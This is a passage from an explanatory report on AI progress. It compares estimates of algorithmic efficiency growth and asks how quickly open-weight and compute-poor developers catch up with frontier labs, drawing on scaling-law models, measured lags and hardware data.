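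The interval is much wider if it also accounts for uncertainty about the form of the equation. Pooling the ten versions that predicted best gives a similar central estimate, 7.8 months, but an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, which is equivalent to a range of 256x to 1.6x a year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extrapolate their trend to a total gain of about 22,000x from 2014 to 2023, but they are wary of the result. The figure comes from compounding a growth rate over nine years, not from direct observation. No model in their data matches another's performance with even 10,000 times less compute.

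A cruder calculation gives a similar rate for more recent years. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the training needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5x a year. GPT-2 is small and old, so the estimate may be a poor guide to savings at today's scale.

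### Benchmark scores and task lengths

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measure progress by test scores instead of loss. Most tests become too easy within a year or two, so they combine many. They assume that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve in the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. Fitting 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests gives every model a capability on one scale, where GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then write:

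**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute when the methods stay the same, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

The estimate of k comes from families of models, each trained by one developer with the same recipe at several sizes. k averages 0.168 across these families, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability, a little over a third of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

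Only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta and each with four models. They give very different answers:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Efficiency growth per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 | 2–10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 1–10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 7–50 |

The headline range of 1x to 50x runs from the bottom of the second interval to the top of the third. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out. When they followed the models with the highest b, whatever their overall capability, the central estimate rose to 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x.

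The same reasoning works with other measures of capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. With all growth rates in logarithms, the equation is:

**growth in efficiency = growth in time horizon / elasticity − growth in training compute**

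The elasticity, which serves as k, is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The resulting estimate of efficiency growth is 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x.

The estimate of algorithmic progress is sensitive to the elasticity of time horizon with respect to effective compute. The time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At the paper's elasticity of 0.454, that growth requires effective compute to increase 13.7-fold a year. If training compute grew 3.9x a year, better algorithms contributed the remaining factor of 3.5. That factor would be 5.0 at an elasticity of 0.40 and 2.8 at 0.50.

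The elasticity comes from just two open model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. For Qwen, the researchers inferred time horizons from ordinary test scores. For Llama, they ran METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. Meta also trained all its Llama 3.1 sizes on the same amount of text, so the largest model had less text per parameter, and the researchers used a scaling law to correct for that.

 

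The choice of model families is a bigger problem than these details. Ho, Denain and colleagues got 20x a year from Llama 3.1, but 4x and 5x from its two predecessors. If generations from one developer can differ that much, a third family could easily change the 3.5x estimate. The method also assumes that closed frontier models gain as much from extra compute as these open ones do.

### The cheapest model at each level

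Catch-up estimates don't use a scaling law. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published the best-known one, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper combines Epoch's compute estimates with capability scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each capability level, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level fell by roughly 16x to 60x a year from 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training.

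The first model on each line strongly affects the gain that the line shows. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute to reach a performance level that its methods could have reached with 30. If a rival reaches the same level with 3 units a year later, the line shows a 33-fold gain, although better methods reduced the compute needed only tenfold.

xAI's Grok 3 is a suspect of this kind. A participant defending the estimate in the forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* preferred the median across levels for that reason, but pointed out that the slopes are also steep at some levels without such models. The same participant expected the absence of many closed models, whose compute nobody outside knows, to make the estimate too low.

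The estimated savings also depend on the performance level that models must reach. OpenAI's 2020 study of algorithmic efficiency found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that a different target would have given a different figure. Early methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so algorithms seem to matter little. But they might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, which makes algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the progress.

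A catch-up estimate tracks the compute needed to match a result that a developer has already achieved, so even a perfect estimate would not measure progress at the frontier. Later developers know that the result is achievable, can read about some of the methods, and can train a small model on a large model's answers (distillation). The leader has none of these advantages when it tries something new.

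### Retraining without the innovations

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with modern methods, replaced one component with an older version (an ablation), and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

The model tested was a Transformer, the network design that has dominated language modelling since its introduction in 2017. Most components saved little compute. A newer activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A better way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, a better optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters) by a factor of 1.67, and moving the step that rescales the network's internal signals by a factor of 1.87.

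Multiplying the savings measured for separate changes exaggerates the total. For four changes made since 2017, the separate savings multiply to 3.55, but reverting all four at once increased the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33. This may be because an old component can work badly in a modern design even if it worked well with the other components of its time.

The total was also far too small to explain the older estimate of 22,000x. At a scale of about 10^15 FLOP, the modern model needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. Including rough figures from other studies for sparse models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings this to about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

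Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training both designs at a range of sizes. With C for compute, the best results followed these curves:

| Design | Loss above the unavoidable 1.9 |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) |

The Transformer's advantage increases with compute because its loss falls faster as compute grows. It is 7.9x at the loss used in the first experiments, 29x at a lower loss, and about 77x at the compute levels of 2017.

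Another gain that grows with scale came from the Chinchilla scaling law, which corrected the balance between model size and training text. The earlier scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues had led developers to make models too large for the amount of text they trained on. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction barely reduces the compute needed at 10^19 FLOP, but reduces it by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the training compute they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

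| Source of the gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Factor | Share of total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

A 3,360x gain over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 is about 2.1x a year. Gundlach and colleagues report a 6.5x gap between this and a gain of 22,000x, which they treat as covering the same period. But the 22,000x covers only the nine years from 2014. Eleven years at 2.7x a year would give about 54,000x, so the gap is about 16x.

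The two papers' estimates differ most for the Transformer. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP, with an interval of 3.2 to 28, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 352. The older method, used by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, attributes most progress to a smooth trend over time, while the newer one attributes most of it to the Transformer, whose value rose as developers spent more.

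The experiments support the newer account only at small scale. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, which implies about 2 × 10^17 FLOP of training compute, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the curves by almost five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total efficiency gain would be 485x or 35,860x, equivalent to 1.8x or 2.6x a year. LSTMs might also do better at scale if researchers tuned them as thoroughly as they have tuned Transformers.

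### Why the answers differ

| Source | What stays fixed | Efficiency growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, without gains from data | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss, with gains from data | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | Length of task | 3.5 | 1.9–37 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Score across many tests | 6 | 1–50 |
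| MIRI | Test score of the cheapest model | | 16–60 |

One reason for the wide ranges is that compute and algorithms have improved together. If compute grew exactly fivefold every year, each newer model would have both more compute and better methods, and no statistical technique could separate the two. Ho, Denain and colleagues find that frontier capability rises by 0.55 a year on their scale. Very different splits fit that trend equally well:

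| k | Growth in compute | Capability gain from compute | Gain left for algorithms | Implied efficiency growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5x | 0.32 | 0.23 | 3x |
| 0.168 | 5x | 0.27 | 0.28 | 5x |
| 0.12 | 5x | 0.19 | 0.36 | 20x |
| 0.168 | 1.6x | 0.08 | 0.47 | 17x |

The last row uses the slower growth in compute among the most capable models after GPT-4. If that rate is right, frontier efficiency may have grown much faster than 6x in those years, although part of the apparent gain would come from compute missing from the training totals. Cunningham and colleagues say the main weakness in this area is the uncertainty of compute figures for models since 2024.

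Models released around the same time use different amounts of compute, which helps to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. But developers don't choose their compute at random, and this can bias the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 note by Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, who argues that correcting for this could cut the older estimate of total progress by about a factor of ten. Spread over nine years, that would lower the annual rate from 3.0x to about 2.4x.

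Post-training explains much of the difference between loss and test scores, because it can greatly improve a model's answers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth ten times the pre-training compute, though these models use much more computation per answer. Spread over two years, that is 3.2x a year. Multiplied by the 2.7x from pre-training, it gives 8.5x, close to the 10x that Cunningham and colleagues attribute to a February 2026 article from Epoch AI. Projecting such a rate forward assumes another shift of the same size every two years.

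Researchers also treat data differently. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues can't separate the effect of better text from that of better use of the same text, so their 2.7x includes both. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up to the ablation study, Gundlach holds the data and model size fixed and gets only about 1.6x a year. Distillation causes a similar problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues exclude distilled models because part of the compute behind them went into the larger model they were distilled from, whereas a search for the model that used the least compute at each capability level will tend to select them.

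Some apparent agreement is therefore accidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of the halving time: 8 months, which Epoch and MIT estimated from published losses; 6 months, a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; and 7.5 months, based on the falling price of using open models. These estimates measure different things, so their closeness adds little confidence.

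### One multiplier for every developer

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms save proportionally more compute at larger training scales. At 10^16 FLOP, they estimate that all the progress from 2012 to 2023 may have reduced the compute needed by only about 20x, or 1.3x a year. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they estimate that the same inventions reduced it by 3,360x. If they are right, the simple identity for effective compute is wrong to give every developer the same algorithmic multiplier.

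Rivals at the frontier are much closer in size than that, but the larger one still gains more from the Transformer, though both gain. A developer with four times its rival's compute would have 9% less avoidable loss than the rival if both used LSTMs, and 12% less if both used Transformers. With LSTMs, it would need almost seven times its rival's compute to get that 12% advantage.

The usual modeling assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. As an extreme alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only a developer with enough compute to use them. If A is 50 and two developers have 10 and 100 units of compute, their capabilities under the usual assumption are 500 and 5,000, a ratio of 10. Under the alternative, they are 100 and 5,000, a ratio of 50.

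Scale dependence also makes the growth rate of efficiency depend on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger sparse Transformers, whose efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant 2x relative to ordinary Transformers. A modeller who applies a historical growth rate to today's methods may therefore be projecting gains that developers have already used up.

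Cunningham and colleagues consider the case against a single multiplier conclusive, but offer another interpretation. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were paying for large runs. If compute became scarce, they might look for methods that work well in small runs, and the bias towards scale could weaken.

The headline numbers are also less direct evidence about competition between today's developers than they appear, because those developers all have the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction already. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main changes made to the Transformer since 2017, the exponent only fell from 0.093 to 0.089, so those changes helped small and large runs almost equally. They didn't test reinforcement learning or newer ways of scaling sparse models, which are the innovations most likely to create differences between developers now.

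## How quickly can a developer with less compute catch up?

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four to seven months. The leading ones now come from Chinese developers, who have far less hardware than their American rivals. In theory, whether a lead like this lasts depends on how performance is measured. Even a developer that outspends its rivals by an ever larger factor eventually loses its advantage on some measures, though it keeps it on others.

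### Falling costs help both sides

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues use this fall in price to illustrate the access effect. The biggest spender also gets more for its money, which is the performance effect.

Suppose three developers spend $100 million, $10 million and $1 million a year on training, and a new capability costs $100 million. If that cost falls 4.5-fold a year, as in the invented example from the first section, the middle developer can afford the capability after about 18 months and the smallest after about three years. By those dates, the largest developer's $100 million buys 10 and 100 times as much effective compute as it did at the start. The access effect therefore ends the leader's monopoly on each capability, but the performance effect lets the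 leader develop new capabilities before the others can. As long as budgets stay constant, the leader stays about 18 months ahead of the middle developer.

Leaders have raised their budgets faster than other developers, which lengthens their lead. They also publish less about their methods than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. This secrecy weakens the access effect for followers but not the performance effect for leaders.

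A ceiling on performance makes it easier to catch up, because once the leader has almost nothing left to gain, every further fall in cost helps only the followers. According to RedMonk (2026), by late 2024 DeepSeek's open model had effectively matched the roughly 96% scored by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. But Pilz and colleagues point out that in a contest such as financial trading or a lawsuit, even a marginally better model can bring most of the reward.

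### A fixed $1,000 against a growing budget

Gundlach and colleagues argue that a leader loses most of its advantage even if its budget grows exponentially. They compare a "meek" developer, which always spends $1,000 on training, with a frontier developer whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows 3.57x a year. This rate is the 5x annual growth in frontier training compute divided by the 1.4x annual growth in FLOP per dollar. Algorithmic progress multiplies both developers' effective compute by a further 2.8 a year, so the total growth is 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92x a year for the meek developer and 5 × 2.8 = 14x for the frontier developer.

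A scaling law of the Chinchilla type turns effective compute C into loss:

**L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7**

No amount of compute removes the last 1.7. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, $1,000 buys 10^20 FLOP, so both developers start with an avoidable loss of 0.85. After t years, the gap between them is:

**gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))**

| Years | Frontier budget | Avoidable loss, fixed budget | Avoidable loss, frontier | Gap |
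|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 5 | $581,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $338 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

The gap widens at first because the developers start at the same level and one improves faster. It narrows later because the frontier developer approaches the lowest loss it can reach. After five years, it can reduce its loss by at most another 0.110, however much it spends, while the meek developer can still reduce its loss by up to 0.295.

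The gap peaks after 3.3 years. This timing barely depends on how fast investment grows. At 2.4x a year, the rate of the longer cost trend, the peak comes after 3.6 years. The scaling exponent affects the timing much more. The value of 0.093 from the ablation experiments in the previous section would delay the peak to 5.6 years, and an older estimate of 0.057 would delay it to about nine years.

Under the same equations, the gap widens when measured in time instead of loss. The meek developer needs 1.93 times as long as the frontier developer to reach any given loss. It matches the frontier's five-year level after 9.7 years and its ten-year level after 19.3 years, so the frontier developer's lead grows by about 11 months every year. The loss gap closes only because each additional month of progress reduces loss by less.

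Real data give the argument mixed support. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best ones priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap between their MMLU-Pro scores had narrowed considerably. But price reflects the cost of running a model, and a model that is cheap to run may have been expensive for its developer to train. When the researchers used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow. They call the data inconclusive.

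### Loss, test scores and task lengths

A small gap in loss could be a large gap in what a model can do. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, take up this objection, and all three writers of the "meek models" paper are among them. They call a measure of performance P "meek" if the gap between two developers disappears in the long run, even though their effective compute grows by different yearly factors, b and a, with b larger than a:

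**P(b^t × C) − P(a^t × C) → 0 as t grows**

They call a measure "mighty" if the gap doesn't disappear. Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. A measure with no upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), provided that its growth is reasonably regular. log(log C) itself grows very slowly, since squaring the amount of compute, C, adds only 0.69 to it, whatever the starting amount. Any measure that rises in proportion to log C is therefore mighty, including the combined capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues.

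The gap between a leader and a follower can shrink on one measure while growing on another. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a model fails each step with probability ε. The longest task it can complete half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. If the leader's model fails 0.1% of steps and the follower's fails 0.2%, the leader's can manage about 690 steps and the follower's about 350. Suppose the rates later fall to 0.01% and 0.03%. The gap in error rates has shrunk fivefold, but the leader's model can now manage about 6,900 steps and the follower's about 2,300, so the gap in task length has grown about thirteenfold.

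Fogelson and colleagues apply this to METR's time horizon. They start a frontier developer and a fixed-budget developer at GPT-4's level in March 2023, and let the frontier's horizon double every seven months. With their growth rates, the fixed-budget developer moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. Their formulas give these results:

| Measure | Frontier after 5 years | Fixed budget after 5 years | Frontier after 10 years | Fixed budget after 10 years |
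|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 14,300 hours | 67 hours |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 96% | 69% | 99.97% | 97.4% |

Fogelson and colleagues present these curves as stylised estimates rather than forecasts. A customer who only needs one-hour tasks would hardly notice the difference after ten years, but one who wants a whole project done unsupervised would find the fixed-budget model almost useless.

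The convergence result therefore holds for loss, exam scores, success on a fixed task and the rate at which a chess program beats human champions. It does not hold for task length, for playing strength against ever better programs, or for the number of nines in a reliability figure such as 99.99%. It also does not hold where the best model takes the whole prize, because the developer with more compute stays slightly ahead even as the gap approaches zero. Which result applies to the two-developer contest of the first section therefore depends on the kind of prize.

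Neither paper's long-run result helps much in predicting the next few years. On measures where the gap between low-budget ("meek") models and the frontier eventually narrows, it also widens first. A real competitor also wouldn't keep its budget fixed at $1,000.

### Measured lags

The most direct evidence comes from comparing release dates. In May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day since January and found the most recent date when the best model overall was not significantly better. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, put the lag at three months.

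Both numbers depend on a lenient test. Epoch repeatedly resamples the benchmark scores and counts an open model as caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. Noisier scores therefore make the lag look shorter. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 in November 2025, so by the stricter test Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

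The gap also looks longer than four months when measured in points. Epoch puts it at 8 points, about as much as OpenAI gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took eight and a half months.

Other tests give lags in a similar range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag from the date when a closed model first reached an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis index. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 result from an index of cyber tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, and The Decoder reports a comparison by Lyptus Research based on the length of hacking tasks.

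| Measure | Open-weight models | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, lenient test | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| ECI, lenient test | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| ECI, strict test | Best available, January to May 2026 | 6 | Epoch AI |
| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 | AISI |
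| Long cyber exercises | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 7 | AISI |
| Length of hacking tasks | Open models up to early 2026 | 5.7 | The Decoder |
| Cyber index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are models from Z.ai. AISI's results fit the argument about task length, because the same model is further behind on long exercises than on short tasks.

The data don't show whether followers are falling further behind. The increase in the lag from three to four months on the ECI is based on five months of releases, and the lag grows by a day every day until the next good open model appears. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

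All these lags measure the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level. In a model of competition, the lead time is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the follower stays a constant distance behind. After five years in the "meek models" example, the fixed-budget developer is where the frontier was 2.4 years earlier, but it needs another 4.7 years to reach the frontier's current level. Using the lag as the lead time therefore understates the lead over a follower that is falling behind.

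### What a lag contains

Open-weight developers aren't always short of compute, so a four-month lag may not be the time that better algorithms take to spread. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (Ihle, 2025) found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Meta matched it with Llama 3.1 405B by using almost twice the compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-4, so that lag doesn't measure how quickly efficiency gains reach a developer with less compute.

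Developers that are behind are also adding compute. Z.ai has built a one-gigawatt data centre using only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. If its next model is closer to the frontier, some of the gain will come from that site. A modeller who attributes the whole gain to the spread of algorithms, then adds a separate term for growth in Z.ai's compute, counts the compute's contribution twice.

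Training compute sometimes explains very little of a follower's progress. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has an ECI of 133 in Epoch's data, and V3.2, released a year later, has 146, although Epoch estimates that training compute rose only 27%. V3.2 is a reasoning model, so much of the gain probably came from post-training. Z.ai likewise attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 to more post-training on the same base model, in a statement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

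The effect of distillation is harder to isolate because followers rarely report how much of it they did. A follower that is six months behind with distillation might be a year behind without it, and it would lose the benefit if the leader stopped offering its model to outsiders. Training on a model's answers also doesn't help much in overtaking that model. A lag measured while the leader keeps releasing models therefore can't show how fast the follower would advance if the leader paused. Pilz and colleagues list other channels, including industrial espionage and employees changing companies.

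The choice of benchmark can change which developer is ahead, and so whether an analyst finds any lag. In figures Z.ai published in August 2026, its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, as eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports.

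Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate is probably too short. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. And closed developers don't always release their best models, so the follower may be catching up with a model the leader has already surpassed internally.

### Chinese developers and their hardware

Huawei's Horinger data centre illustrates the hardware gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it holds 81,000 H100e, draws 170 megawatts for computing and cost $6.4 billion. Its capacity is about 5% of Colossus 2's. Epoch's own comparison gives 7%, but may use figures from a different date.

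Horinger also provides less computing power per dollar and per watt than a site full of Nvidia's GB200 chips would. Each H100e at Horinger cost about $79,000 and draws about 2,100 watts. At a GB200 site, each would draw about 830 watts and cost roughly $32,000, based on Epoch's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100e by early 2028, 1.7 times its present size.

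Supply is a tighter limit than price. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and gets almost three times as much computing speed from each gigabyte. Epoch expects the memory gap to fall to 11x by 2028 and the gap in speed per gigabyte to rise to 9x. Multiplying the two gives a total gap in computing speed of about 200x in 2026 and 100x in 2028.

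Chinese developers aren't as far behind as Huawei, though, because they also use Nvidia chips. Epoch AI expects them to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented. Since 2022, China has received about a seventh as much AI computing capacity as the United States.

Most measured lags are shorter than even a sevenfold gap in compute would predict. If effective compute at the frontier grows 13.5x a year (5x from compute times 2.7x from better algorithms), a developer using the same methods would be nine months behind with a seventh of the leader's compute and 21 months behind with a hundredth. Slower growth at the frontier would make both lags longer. Distillation, heavy post-training, lenient tests and inefficient leaders could all explain part of the difference between predicted and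 measured lags.

Models trained with very different amounts of compute can get similar ECI scores. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148.2 and used an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. xAI's Grok 4, released less than seven months earlier, scores 147.4 and used an estimated 86 times as much compute, although that compute estimate is speculative and the intervals for the two scores overlap. If better algorithms alone explained the difference, they would have to cut the compute needed more than 3,000-fold a year, far above even MIRI's estimate of 60-fold. More plausibly, xAI got unusually little out of its compute, or Moonshot benefited from compute that other developers had used.

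A developer's total compute predicts its rank better than the size of a single training run does. Among the flagship models in Epoch's May 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has an ECI of 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The four developers rank in the same order by Epoch's median estimates of their compute at the end of 2025. The differences in score are too small to rule out luck, but the best open-weight Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, scores below all four. Pilz and colleagues predict this pattern, in which the best-funded developers reach new capabilities first and others follow. A modeller can reasonably use total compute to help predict who leads, but deriving the followers' lag from compute alone would overstate it.

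The effect of chip export controls depends as much on how capability is measured as on the size of the hardware gap. Fogelson and colleagues argue that if performance has an upper limit, the controls merely delay a rival whose effective compute keeps growing exponentially. The controls can preserve a lasting gap if longer tasks or greater strength keep adding value.

A shortage of chips also limits how many customers a follower can serve with a model it has already trained. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. People familiar with the project told Bloomberg that DeepSeek will use the chips to run models, not train them (TechNode, 2026). A follower can partly avoid the limit on customers by publishing the model's weights, which lets any company with spare chips run it, but that company can keep the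 revenue.

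## How far ahead can the trends be extended?

The leading developers' compute could plausibly keep growing four- to fivefold a year until about 2028. Sustaining that rate for longer would require either a few companies to take most of the world's AI chips or investment in AI to more than double every year. Past forecasts are another reason for caution, because the best-known growth rate stopped applying at about the time OpenAI published it.

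### Past forecasts

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is growth of 11.5x a year. AlphaGo Zero used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. OpenAI didn't predict that the trend would last, but said that as long as it continued, people should prepare for systems far more capable than those of 2018.

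OpenAI's trend didn't last. A forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021. At OpenAI's rate, it would have doubled about ten times, a thousandfold increase.

There were two reasons in 2018 to doubt that the trend would continue. The trend line ended at AlphaGo Zero, one of the two outliers that also distort later trends. The growth was also too expensive to continue, as *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) argued within two months. If training compute grows 11.5x a year and chips provide 1.4x as much compute per dollar each year, spending has to grow 8.2x a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $10 million in 2018 would have cost about $45 billion in 2022.

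In their 2024 analysis for Epoch AI, Sevilla and Roldán suggest, without much confidence, that the slowdown occurred because training runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better chips. Before 2018, experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it.

Sevilla and Roldán also checked which annual growth rates would have predicted the training compute of later models, starting from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. Rates of 4x and 5x a year match the later models well, but they come from data that include those models. A forecaster in mid-2020 would have found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models.

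| Growth factor applied from GPT-3 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2, notable models up to 2020 | 8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 4, with hindsight | 1.5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 5, with hindsight | 2.7 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| 6.9, frontier models up to 2020 | 7 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 11.5, OpenAI's trend of 2018 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| Epoch's estimate of actual compute | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

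Forecasts from the frontier rate, the natural choice for frontier models, were about three times too high for GPT-4 and five times too high for Gemini. The true values lay between the forecasts from the two 2020 rates, but by December 2023 those forecasts differed by a factor of 15.

Forecasts of training costs have a shorter record. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues extended their trend of 2.4x growth a year from GPT-4's $40 million and predicted a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027. Grok 4, at an estimated $500 million in July 2025, cost more than that trend implied. Growth of 2.4x a year from Grok 4 would have taken costs past $1 billion in spring 2026, so the predicted date looks slightly late. The forecast remains unconfirmed because no public estimate shows a run that expensive.

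Cottier and colleagues also report a faster forecast from Dario Amodei, who expected a single training run to cost close to $1 billion in 2024 and up to $10 billion within the following two years. The 2024 figure was probably too high, since GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, cost roughly $390 million at rental prices. A $10 billion run in 2026 would take a fifth of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute that year, whereas its final training runs in 2024 took about 7% of its compute spending.

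*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed fixed levels of training compute. Kumar and Manning studied this because the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The table gives their median forecasts of the cumulative number of models, with 90% ranges in brackets.

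| Training compute above | Known in April 2025 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

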